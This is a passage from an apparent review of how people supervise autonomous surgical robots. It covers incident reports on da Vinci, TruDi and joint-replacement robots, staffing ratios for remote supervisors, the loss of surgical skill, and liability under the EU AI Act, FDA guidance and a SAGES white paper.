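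Hospitals' own records give an idea of how much the database misses. Alemzadeh and colleagues found an average malfunction rate of 3% in studies from individual hospitals, about six times the rate in MAUDE. In *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025) pooled published studies and found that malfunctions forced a conversion in 0.09% of operations, four times the rate in Hsieh and Huang's reports. But the pooled malfunction rates were much lower than 3%, at 0.1% for the robot and 0.4% for its instruments, so the published studies also disagree widely.

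### AI tools for navigation and imaging

Incident reports on AI tools are newer and harder to interpret. A Reuters investigation, republished in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may have nothing to do with AI, or the people who filed them may not have known that the AI was at fault.

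The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The surgeon moves the instruments by hand. Acclarent, which sells TruDi, added machine learning to it in 2021.

| Tool | What people alleged | What is established | Manufacturer's or seller's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruDi | Wrong instrument positions; at least 10 injuries, including two strokes; AI contributed to the strokes | The FDA received the reports, and two patients sued. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims | Acclarent denies the claims. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, sees no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury |
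| Sonio Detect, for prenatal ultrasound | The AI attached the wrong labels to parts of the fetus | The FDA received a report, which did not mention harm | Samsung Medison says the report does not indicate a safety issue |
| Medtronic's implanted heart monitors | The AI missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, in at least 16 reports | The FDA received the reports, none of which mentioned an injury | Medtronic reviewed 16 episodes and concluded that the device had missed one event |

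The FDA received eight incident reports about TruDi in about three years before Acclarent added AI to it, and at least 100 in about four years afterward. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but nobody can calculate whether the risk rose without knowing how many operations used TruDi in each period.

It is also unclear how the AI would have caused the alleged errors. Acclarent described the AI as identifying anatomy and calculating a path between two points, but most of the injury reports alleged that the system showed instruments in the wrong place. A registration error could cause this even if the AI made no mistake. One lawsuit claims that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, but Reuters could not verify this claim either. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to lawsuits, so the two cases are not independent evidence about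 the device.

If the lawsuits are right, the surgeon relied on a display that was wrong about something he could not see directly. A lawyer for one patient told the court that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Reuters could not review those records. A supervisor who relied on the same kind of display to approve a robot's movement could make the same mistake.

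### Systems that guide a bone cut

Robots that mill bone by themselves would offer the closest comparison with supervised autonomy, but the nearest detailed set of incidents comes from systems that guide or limit a cut while the surgeon makes it. With these systems, as with an autonomous milling robot, the surgeon depends on the machine to keep the cut within an agreed plan. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) examines 140 reports to the Australian regulator about joint-replacement systems, dated July 2012 to December 2025. Companies submitted 137 of them.

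Nine of the 45 reports about the Mako robot described cuts beyond the planned limits. In one, the cuts were 1.5 to 3 mm too deep even though the robot's boundary, which is supposed to resist movement past those limits, was active. Of the 46 reports about another system, ROSA, 27 described a difference between the planned and actual cut. Only nine ROSA reports carried the code for a wrong output, so a search by that code would have missed most of these errors.

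In one Mako operation, the team loaded the scan for the wrong side of the patient's body. Before any cutting began, someone noticed that the registration did not match. The fault was visible, there was plenty of time, and stopping kept the patient safe. A pause for approval can catch this kind of error if someone checks independently.

In eight reports about an older Zimmer navigation system, which guides surgeons without a robot arm, the display disagreed with the result of the operation, but no error message appeared. In one case the screen showed that the surgeon had restored the hip's offset, the sideways distance between the thigh bone and the joint, but scans after the operation showed otherwise. The surgeon needed a separate measurement to detect the error, because even careful watching of the screen would not have revealed it. In a ROSA operation, a separate measurement did reveal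 a 13 mm cut where the plan was 9.5 mm, but only after the bone had been removed.

Two other Mako reports described an arm that locked during cutting. In the published example, it locked inside the joint, and again after a restart. The surgeon could see the problem immediately, but the team still had to reset the arm's position and repeat part of the cut. A robot that freezes when it detects a fault is safe only if freezing doesn't trap an instrument in the patient.

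A surgeon can also see a fault, have time to act and still carry on. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe a heart or chest operation in which an electronic part failed and the da Vinci entered an unrecoverable error state. The surgeon chose to have the camera moved by hand instead of switching to another surgical method. The operation became very long, the gas that held the patient's chest or abdomen open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues blame the failed part and inadequate training as well as the surgeon's decision. A rule for when to stop using the robot might have helped more than another alarm.

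Missing alarms are harder to notice. Between January and April 2025, the Australian regulator received 11 reports that software for the NAVIO and Cori systems had failed to warn surgeons about a planned cut that could notch the front of the thigh bone, which makes a later fracture more likely. In one operation the surgeon made the cut too aggressively and smoothed the bone by hand. Each report depended on somebody realising that a warning should have appeared. A surgeon who took the lack of a warning to mean that the plan was safe might never have reported a problem.

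### When the supervisor approves the mistake

Suppose the clipping robot misidentifies the main bile duct as the cystic duct and requests approval to place a clip. The supervisor makes the same mistake and approves. The robot then places the clip where it proposed. No part breaks and no error code appears, so there is no obvious malfunction to report.

The patient may become ill days later, and the hospital may treat the injury as a known complication of gallbladder surgery. It has to report the injury only if someone suspects that the robot contributed. The supervisor is best placed to suspect this, but would have to report a decision they approved.

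Existing reports overrepresent mechanical faults relative to human ones. Alemzadeh and colleagues warn that people are less likely to report incidents caused by human error. Among 410 injury reports from 2000 to 2012, 62% involved a device malfunction and only 7.1% a mistake by the surgeon or staff. These percentages probably reflect what people report more than what injures patients. When a human supervisor approves a machine's error, both have made a mistake, and a report that describes only one of the mistakes will hide the failure of supervision.

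MAUDE will also usually lack reports of mistakes that a supervisor approved but that caused no serious harm. If surgeons in hospitals accepted wrong suggestions as often as they did in the cutting-line experiment, and the patients recovered normally, the database might contain no reports of this. It would also miss many slow takeovers, unnecessary interventions and errors that the supervisor caught in time.

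Incident reports leave out the errors that supervisors caught, so readers can't calculate a supervisor's miss rate from them. Five reported injuries from approved errors could mean that supervisors missed five of the robot's 10 errors, or five of 5,000.

To calculate the miss rate, a hospital would have to record every proposal by the robot, what the supervisor saw and decided, and whether the proposal was right. *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, a 2026 study of 50 patients at a British hospital, used a checklist that covered uneventful operations too, so its figures have a denominator, which MAUDE lacks. It reported a malfunction in one of 48 operations, a switch to the conventional technique in two of 39, and no inaccurate registrations in 48. But the operating surgeons themselves reviewed the scans taken afterwards. Someone other than the supervisor would have to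 check for approved errors, because a supervisor who mistook the bile duct for the cystic duct during the operation could easily do so again when watching the recording.

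## Staffing, skill and the design of the workplace

Researchers who observe operations in person see small daily problems, such as an instruction that nobody heard, that are rarely recorded in incident databases. The teams they have watched used teleoperated robots, with the surgeon at a console in the same room as the patient. No published study appears to have compared ways of staffing operations by autonomous robots, so the best evidence on how many patients one person can supervise comes from anaesthesia, intensive care and driverless cars.

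### Teams around a robot

*Human factors in robotic assisted surgery* (Catchpole, Bisantz and colleagues, 2019) reports that observers of 89 operations with da Vinci robots counted an average of 9.62 flow disruptions an hour, or about one every six minutes. Flow disruptions are events that interrupt the normal progress of an operation. Most of the disruptions came from problems with coordination, communication, equipment or training. Surgery in general has a disruption every 5 to 15 minutes, so robots don't obviously make disruptions more frequent, but they seem to bring more problems with equipment and training.

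The rate was highest during docking, when staff move the robot to the table and connect its arms. An autonomous robot would still need people to do this.

Nearly 60% of the communication disruptions were repetitions. At an ordinary operating table, a surgeon who asks for a clamp sees the nurse turn towards the tray and knows that the nurse heard. A surgeon at a closed console sees only the inside of the patient, so if nobody answers aloud, the surgeon can't tell whether the nurse heard and asks again. The nurse can't see where the surgeon is looking either, and may not know who the request was for.

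Surgical teams change how they communicate when the surgeon works from a console. Catchpole and colleagues describe British research in which surgeons at the console used people's names and made longer, more explicit requests than in ordinary keyhole surgery. Staff learned to confirm aloud anything the surgeon couldn't see on the screen. They seemed to respond less reliably when the surgeon spoke after a long silence without first getting their attention. This could matter for someone supervising a robot, who may say little for most of an operation and then may need to say something urgent.

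Surgeons also point with the camera, for example by centring the picture on the spot that an assistant should rinse. A supervisor could not do this if the robot controlled the camera. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, also accepts spoken instructions, so it might act on a remark meant for the nurse in a room where people are already unsure whom the surgeon is addressing.

*Speech communication interference in the robotic operating room* (Sutkin, Steele and Brommelsiek, 2024) reports 687 miscommunications in 78 robotic operations observed over 215 hours, ranging from one to 28 per operation. About a fifth happened at a critical moment, and 94.8% delayed the operation. The researchers suggest headsets, a better speaker, a console nearer the table and noisy equipment further away. But 66.1% of the miscommunications arose because people were busy with other tasks, while loud noise caused only 10.8%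 and overlapping conversations 4.2%. A nurse who is counting swabs can miss a message even with a headset, so the sender still needs to hear a reply.

It is less clear how much harm these problems do. *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery* (Nyein, Canady and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 studies. In one, disruptions lengthened operations by more than 32%, while another found no direct link with complications. Staff also disagree about whether robots make communication harder. In *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views regarding the practice and governance*, half of the 87 respondents said they do not and 39% said they do, but 93% wanted communication training for the whole team.

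The assistant surgeon at the bedside often carries information between the console surgeon and the anaesthetist. In *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*, one assistant surgeon described the role as a kind of link between the two. An anaesthetist could accept silence from the console surgeon as long as the assistant turned to show they had heard. A supervisor in another city would rely on the assistant even more.

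Remote supervisors may also be strangers to the people in the room. *The Association Between Surgeon-Anesthesiologist Dyad Familiarity* (2026) found that heart surgery patients had 1.9 times the odds of death when their surgeon and anaesthetist were among the pairs who had worked together least, compared with those who had worked together most. The researchers adjusted for other differences, but unfamiliar pairs may still have treated more emergencies. A hospital could reduce the risk by using the same few supervisors instead of whoever is free in a national pool.

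### How often two patients need help at once

Suppose one remote supervisor looks after four operations, and each robot needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that no operation needs help at a given moment is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or 17.1%. That leaves 1.4% of the time when two or more need help at once, or about seven minutes in an eight-hour day.

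The seven-minute average includes long periods when no operation needs the supervisor, so it doesn't measure the risk to a patient whose robot has just requested help. The chance that the supervisor is already busy with one of the other three operations is 1 − 0.95³, or about one in seven.

| Operations per supervisor | Share of the time when two or more need help | Chance that a patient who needs help finds the supervisor busy |
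|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 5.7% | 30.2% |

The real figures would probably be worse, because several operations can need help at once for the same reason. A fault in the supervisor's network connection would affect all four robots, and a software update could make them all hesitate at the same step. A power cut could stop every robot in one hospital. Artifon and colleagues describe a telesurgery operation in São Paulo in which a battery supply prevented such a stoppage.

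Suppose each operation still needs help 5% of the time, but one percentage point of that now comes from faults that affect all four at once. Two or more operations then need help 1.9% of the time, up only slightly from 1.4%. The chance that all four need help at any moment rises much more, from about six in a million to one in a hundred. Over an eight-hour day, that is an increase from a fifth of a second to nearly five minutes, during which at least three of the patients would depend entirely on the people beside them.

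The 5% also assumes that a robot can detect when it needs help. If supervision has to cover errors that the robot doesn't detect, every operation needs a supervisor throughout.

### Anaesthetists with several rooms

Anaesthetists in the United States often direct the care of several patients at once. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) uses a year of records from 24 operating rooms in one hospital to calculate how often more rooms would have needed an anaesthetist at the same time than there were anaesthetists available. An anaesthetist had to be present when, for example, a patient was going to sleep, was waking up or had dangerously low blood pressure.

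With one anaesthetist for every two rooms, there would have been too few anaesthetists for at least five minutes on 35% of days. Most of the peaks in demand came before 8 a.m., when many operations began together.

This is far from what would happen if the rooms needed help independently of one another. If each of the 24 rooms needed an anaesthetist a fifth of the time, at random, more rooms would need one at once than the 12 anaesthetists could cover for only about eight seconds in a ten-hour day.

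Most of these demands were predictable, and abnormal heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen made up only about 15% of the critical minutes. Hospitals could therefore solve much of the problem by staggering the first operations or adding staff early in the day. In an earlier French simulation, one extra anaesthetist with no assigned rooms greatly reduced shortages. Robots that started gallbladder removals together would also tend to reach the first clip together, so the same remedies should help with planned approvals, though less with sudden bleeds.

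Two anaesthetists, Abouleish and Stead, criticised the study, arguing that in practice a case may wait and colleagues cover for one another. The calculation already let any free anaesthetist help in any room, so their point about waiting is the stronger one. A patient who is still awake can wait 20 minutes, and a robot that has paused safely before placing a clip can probably wait a while too, but a patient with a torn artery can't.

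*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) compared outcomes for 578,815 matched patients at 23 American hospitals.

| Operations per anaesthetist, on average | Patients who died or had a major complication |
|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% |

The first and last groups differed by one death or major complication for about every 145 patients. The study was observational, so the busiest anaesthetists may have worked on days or in hospitals that differed in other ways. But the risk rose with workload in a large, carefully matched sample, which makes a real effect plausible.

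These patients had a nurse anaesthetist or another trained clinician in the room throughout every operation, as University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* explains. If supervising more operations at once does harm even with that clinician present, leaving a robot with nobody qualified beside it would be much riskier. The study therefore supports having a bedside surgeon for every patient, but it can't be used to set a safe number of robots per supervisor.

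### Intensive care and driverless cars

Remote intensive care is closer to remote supervision in that the specialist sees the patients only through cameras and monitors. In an early study, *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes*, deaths in intensive care fell from 7.9% to 3.8% after a hospital introduced remote care. Deaths during the whole hospital stay fell less, from 8.8% to 6.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some deaths may therefore have been delayed until later in the stay rather than prevented.

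Randomised trials have been less encouraging. In *Telemedicine in adult intensive care*, Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues (2025) found 26 controlled studies, only three of them randomised. Two of these found no clear difference in deaths in intensive care, and the third favoured ordinary care. The reviewers had very low certainty in these results.

*Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* reports that one of the trials, in Berlin, did improve how closely staff followed good practice. It suggests that relying so heavily on the specialist doctor may have limited the benefit to patients. A hospital can't assume that adding a remote expert will make patients safer, especially if the bedside team can't carry out the expert's advice. However, remote intensive care often consists of daily rounds and consultations, so these trials provide little evidence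 about emergencies that need a response within seconds.

Driverless-car companies already have one person help many machines. Cruise, an American company that has since closed its robotaxi business, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time in complex city driving. It said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The assistants gave guidance when a car sent a request and did not watch every car all the time.

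Remote supervisors can fall behind when many machines need help for the same reason, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote human for confirmation. The power cut put out lights across much of the city, and so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. Some cars stood still and blocked traffic. Waymo's explanation closely matches the calculation above.

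### One supervisor per patient, or several patients per supervisor

*Ethics in the operating room* discusses overlapping surgery, a form of shared supervision in which a lead surgeon is in charge of two operating rooms and does or oversees only the most important parts of each operation. Junior surgeons stay with the patients and do the rest. Supporters say this lets more patients benefit from the best surgeons and gives trainees experience. Critics fear that complications will increase and that the lead surgeon's attention will be divided.

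*Double trouble with double-booking* (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022) reports that Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston paid more than $33 million in settlements over double-booked surgery, without accepting liability. Evidence on the safety of the practice is hard to interpret. *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes* (Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues, 2023) notes that a study of 87,000 operations did not record what the surgeons were doing during the overlap or how experienced the junior staff were. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the lead surgeon missed an important part of the operation or only the closing of the wound.

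Close supervision doesn't always improve results. In *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, patients of unsupervised trainees were about as likely to die as patients of supervised trainees (hazard ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.16). Hospitals presumably let trainees operate alone only after they had shown they could, and only on suitable patients. Hospitals could let a robot perform a particular step alone on the same basis, but the trainees had human judgement about when to call for help.

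The argument for one supervisor per patient is that someone helping another patient can't see those unrecognised errors and loses awareness of the first operation while away. There is also no record yet of how often these robots fail in patients, so nobody can say whether the right figure is 5% or 20%.

Shared supervision could still bring benefits later. Watching one reliable robot for hours is dull, and a supervisor who moves between several operations might stay more alert, although nobody has tested this with surgical robots. If each robot paused before every clip and cut, the supervisor could concentrate on those decisions, as a lead surgeon does in overlapping surgery. A small hospital might also get access at night to a specialist it could not employ itself.

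Sharing one supervisor among several operations saves surgeons only if some patients don't need a surgeon at the bedside. If one surgeon supervises four operations and each patient also has a surgeon at the bedside, the operations occupy five surgeons, one more than if four surgeons had operated themselves. Someone other than a surgeon could stand at the bedside, if that is safe, or one bedside surgeon could cover several rooms, but that brings back the problem of simultaneous emergencies.

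There is little evidence on whether staff other than doctors could do the bedside assistant's job. *The robotic PIANO* calls the assistant indispensable during bleeding, instrument failure and emergency access. It cites a 2026 review that found only three studies comparing doctors with other staff in this role, all observational. For the first patients, the only arrangement the evidence can justify is one supervisor per patient. A hospital could later test sharing supervisors by giving one supervisor two robots, while a second person watched each robot and recorded what the supervisor missed.

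### Keeping the skill to take over

A supervisor who rarely operates may lose the ability to finish an operation by hand. The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The AI used in colonoscopy only advises the doctor, by marking possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without such software at four Polish centres before and after they started using it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

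Critics have pointed out that the study was not randomised and that the centres did many more colonoscopies after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have searched less carefully because they had come to expect help. That habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the harm to a patient whose growth was missed would be the same.

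Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies still handle the instrument themselves. Surgeons who supervise a robot would lose practice with their hands as well as their eyes, so their skills could decline more. There is no direct evidence of this yet. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* says that nobody has established a loss of manual skill from AI in heart surgery, though it describes the risk as plausible.

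Some of the necessary skill is not manual. In the da Vinci observations, surgeons with more than 700 robotic operations had about 8 disruptions an hour, compared with 13 for those with fewer than 250. Catchpole and colleagues think the experienced surgeons were better at directing the team and anticipating trouble. If so, this ability keeps improving over hundreds of operations, and a surgeon who moved into supervision early in their career might never acquire it.

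Supervisors could maintain their skills by continuing to operate, but their manual work would have to include ordinary operations as well as difficult ones. Suppose that a tenth of patients had anatomy that the robot could not handle, about the share of pig tissue that Hansen and colleagues excluded. A surgeon who was responsible for 200 gallbladder patients a year and operated only on those the robot could not handle would do 20 operations by hand, all of them difficult, with little practice to prepare for them. Trainees particularly need ordinary operations, because they have to learn what normal anatomy looks like before they can recognise the exceptions.

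Nobody knows how many manual operations surgeons would need to perform to maintain their skills. A quota also becomes harder to defend as robots improve. If a robot were clearly safer than a surgeon at routine gallbladder removal, the patients who had manual surgery would bear extra risk so that the surgeon stayed able to rescue others.

Planned takeovers could provide some practice with less of this conflict. The supervisor could take control at a safe moment once or twice in a routine operation, complete the next step and hand control back. This would let the supervisor practise the transfer itself, which full manual operations don't. The transfer can go wrong in both directions, as the fourth rabbit and the kitchen robot showed, so teams should begin on models.

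Rare emergencies still require simulation. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* recommends rehearsing loss of navigation, corrupted data, wrong prompts, device failure, emergency conversion to open surgery and disagreement between the algorithm and what the surgeon finds. It also recommends that training programmes measure how well people perform with the AI switched off. The most useful test for a supervisor would start partway through a step, with blood already visible.

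### A workplace in parts

The table describes one possible workplace for supervised autonomy. "Tested" means researchers have tried something similar with surgical teams, surgical robots or surgical images, but no one has tried any of these arrangements with an autonomous robot and human patients.

| Part | Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's station | Headset, endoscope picture, view of the room and patient monitors in one place | Partly tested, with teleoperated robots |
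| Bedside team | A surgeon who can finish the operation, and a named person to keep the anaesthetist informed | Borrowed from telesurgery |
| Technical staff | An operator for the robot and an engineer for software and connections | Proposed |
| Authority to stop | Anyone can pause the robot, but only the supervisor can restart it | Proposed |
| Approval points | The robot waits before each clip or cut | Tested in small experiments |
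| Shift length | A fixed limit on continuous watching | Borrowed from airport security |
| Drills with planted errors | Supervisors judge proposals that include known mistakes | Borrowed from airport security |
| Manual operating quota | A minimum number of routine operations by hand | Proposed |
| Review of recordings | Someone else checks the supervisor's decisions afterwards | Borrowed from surgical coaching |

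**The station and the bedside team.** Nyein and colleagues found studies in which wireless systems improved communication. An open console may also help. In *Challenges and opportunities in the implementation of a new robotic system*, surgeons and nurses valued seeing one another around the open Dexter console, although anaesthetists noticed no difference. Neither result shows that a supervisor would catch more of a robot's errors. A supervisor in the building could sit within sight of the team, while one in another city would need a camera showing the room and a way to see who is speaking.

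Making the surgeon more comfortable can also shift physical strain to the bedside team. In 15 robotic prostate operations described by Catchpole and colleagues, surgeons assisting at the bedside spent 58% of the time with their necks in demanding positions, compared with 24% for those at the console. Hospitals that plan rest for supervisors should also plan it for the bedside team, whose members may have to take over.

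*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an article in *Frontiers in Science*, predicts that surgeons will remain in charge but spend more of their time supervising and coordinating. Scrub nurses, who now pass instruments, would oversee robots that do so. Circulating nurses, who now fetch supplies, would coordinate delivery robots. Hospitals would also employ robot operators to calibrate the machines and fix faults, engineers to make different systems work together, and data scientists to check how the AI performs. These are informed predictions, and the article doesn't test whether teams organised this way do better.

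Cho and colleagues expect another kind of operator, who would verify an algorithm's output before a robot drills or places an implant and might have no traditional clinical title. Adding a second checker could catch more errors, but it would also lead to more correct output being rejected. If two people as accurate as the surgeons in the cutting-line experiment checked independently and either could reject, they would catch 63% of the wrong lines but also reject 41% of the correct ones. In practice they would catch fewer errors, because two people looking at the same unclear picture tend to make the same mistakes. The second checker would add more by using different information, such as a measurement or another camera angle.

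**Authority to stop.** Giving more people access to the AI's output means more of them may notice a problem, but the *Frontiers* article warns that it may also leave the team unsure who is in charge. Separating the right to pause from the right to continue would resolve much of this uncertainty. A nurse who sees blood in the suction bottle could pause the robot without proving that something is wrong, and the supervisor would then decide what to do. If the robot were in the middle of a cut, it might have to finish closing or release the tissue before pausing. The bedside surgeon would need authority to take over at any time without asking.

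**Approval points and shifts.** Pauses are technically easy, as the rabbit and gallbladder experiments showed. It is harder to keep the supervisor's approval from becoming a habit. Fixed breaks may help. Under European rules, airport staff who look at X-ray images should normally do so for no more than 20 minutes at a time. That limit is a sensible starting point for an experiment, but a surgeon can't always hand over after 20 minutes, and each new supervisor has to learn what has happened. The best time to change would be at a planned pause, with both people looking at the same picture.

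**Drills with planted errors.** Airport-security software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, to keep staff alert and measure what they miss. A hospital could do something similar with recorded operations, or on a model, by mixing wrong clip positions with correct ones. This would give it a miss rate for each supervisor, which incident reports can't provide. Each supervisor would need to be tested on many planted errors, because one who catches all 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such errors, and one who catches all 60 could be missing up to about 5%.

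Planting errors during a real operation would be riskier than planting them in a simulation. The software would have to prevent the robot from ever acting on a false proposal, and a supervisor who had seen many fake errors might mistake a real one for a test. Simulation avoids both problems, although people may behave differently when they know that no patient is involved. Hospitals could also test whether the drills work. Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, evaluated a checklist for common da Vinci faults in a randomised study of simulated operations with 31 surgeons and trainees. The same design could compare supervisors who had practised with planted errors with those who had not.

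**Review of recordings.** A hospital could start recording and reviewing operations before it owned an autonomous robot. O'Keeffe (2026), in *The digital scalpel*, argues that for most hospitals, recording with structured review has better evidence behind it than live AI guidance and costs less. To check supervision, the recording would also have to show how long the supervisor took to answer each of the robot's proposals. Reviewers should judge each proposal before they learn what the supervisor decided, or they may simply agree with the supervisor. Staff may resist such close recording, and the *Frontiers* article warns that it could discourage teams from taking on high-risk patients. A hospital should therefore agree with its staff beforehand who may see the recordings and for what purposes.

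## Responsibility in law, professional guidance and patients' views

When a supervisor approves a robot's mistake and a patient is hurt, a court may have to decide who pays damages, and the hospital has to decide who should change how they work. Lawmakers and surgeons have written a lot about AI in surgery, but mostly about software that gives advice. Robots with learned policies are still at the preclinical stage, so the law on supervising them has to come from rules written for other machines.

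### The oversight duty in the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sets a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. This legal category covers AI in medical devices that an independent body has to assess before sale. The manufacturer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in a way that suits its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing it must be able to:

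- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the AI Act places the duty of human oversight first on the manufacturer, rather than the surgeon. Hospitals also have a duty. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk AI must still ensure that the people overseeing it are competent, although lawmakers have relaxed a more general duty to train staff about AI.

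The wording on automation bias is weak. It requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of the tendency, and a manufacturer might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. But doctors who had taken a course on AI still followed an AI's wrong advice, so awareness does not guarantee that supervisors will check well. The requirement that oversight be effective is more useful, because a manufacturer could hardly claim to meet it if most supervisors approved most of the robot's errors. The "safe state" is hard to provide in surgery, because stopping halfway through a cut can do harm.

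The AI Act is a product safety law. It does not determine who compensates an injured patient, which is mostly a matter for national courts.

### Medical device law and the new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and its main effect for surgical robots is a delay.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
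| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where device law can replace AI Act requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules, including Article 14, begin to apply to medical devices |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms the 2028 date, which is a year later than the original one, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act will cover a system sold before then only if its design changes significantly after that date, and the test applies to each type and model. Manufacturers and regulators could easily disagree about whether retraining a robot's policy on new operations is a significant change.

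Medical devices already have their own EU regulation, and manufacturers had asked whether they also needed to follow the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers the question settled by the political agreement of May 2026, which kept AI-enabled devices among the high-risk systems. However, the Commission can now limit some AI Act requirements where device law protects patients equally well. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the deadline for those decisions. The Commission could limit the oversight duty, so manufacturers do not yet know exactly which rules will apply in 2028.

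The amendment also narrows what counts as a "safety component", which is one of two routes by which AI in a product becomes high-risk. Its preamble excludes AI intended only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience. A failure detector is meant to prevent harm, but a manufacturer could describe the policy that moves the clip applier as automation. The detector could then need stricter oversight than the policy it monitors, which would be perverse. However, the other route covers AI that is itself a medical device, and a regulator might well treat the whole robot as one.

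On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to support removing duplicate requirements for medical devices that use AI. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants hospitals to have rules on the human supervision of high-risk devices. The full Parliament must still vote and then negotiate with national governments. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the warning is reasonable if device law has no equivalent of the Act's Article 14.

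### The FDA's position

In the United States, the FDA has issued final guidance on AI software in general but is still developing its position on autonomous surgical robots through its draft guidance and December workshop. The FDA's clearances so far rely on a surgeon's review, and none covers a learned policy that operates on soft tissue.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes two pieces of FDA guidance that bear on supervision. One, from 2025, lets a manufacturer plan changes to AI software in advance if it describes the changes, how it will test them and what effect they could have. The review adds that evidence for one version of a model does not automatically apply to the next. A supervisor's experience does not automatically apply either, because an updated robot may no longer correct a slip that it always corrected before.

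The second guidance document, from 2026, concerns advisory software that the FDA does not regulate as a device. Under it, health professionals should be able to review the basis of a recommendation themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. The guidance does not govern a robot that moves instruments inside a patient, because such a robot is a device, but its standard is also a sensible one for approving the placement of a surgical clip. A supervisor who sees only the robot's label for a tube and a moment of video could not meet that standard.

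### How SAGES divides the risk

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) published a white paper on liability in June 2026. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) divide the risks by where they arise. Most of their examples concern AI that advises, but they also consider robots that perform parts of an operation.

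| Source of risk | Example | Possible grounds for liability |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Software with 98% accuracy at identifying surgical events misses bleeding hidden by smoke | The developer designed or tested it badly, or did not warn about its limits |
| The surgeon | A surgeon dismisses a correct finding from the AI and cuts the main bile duct | The surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague |
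| The hospital | The AI gets worse over time and nobody checks until a patient is hurt | The hospital chose, maintained or monitored it badly |

Several of these failures can combine. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a bile duct injury that follows two failures by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon. Any one of the five might have been harmless without the others, so more than one party could be liable.

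The surgeon is still the final decision-maker in law, in professional guidance and in patients' view. Courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool, and have held them liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. A surgeon who follows flawed advice is negligent if a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised the flaw, so a supervising surgeon might not be negligent for missing an error that a prudent surgeon would also have missed. Always rejecting the AI's advice does not protect surgeons either. In a survey that Hashimoto and colleagues cite, members of the public did not think doctors were safer from blame if they refused an AI's advice to depart from standard care.

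Contracts can also affect who pays. A company may supply its system on condition that the hospital accepts the legal risk, so a hospital should read those clauses before it asks its surgeons to supervise.

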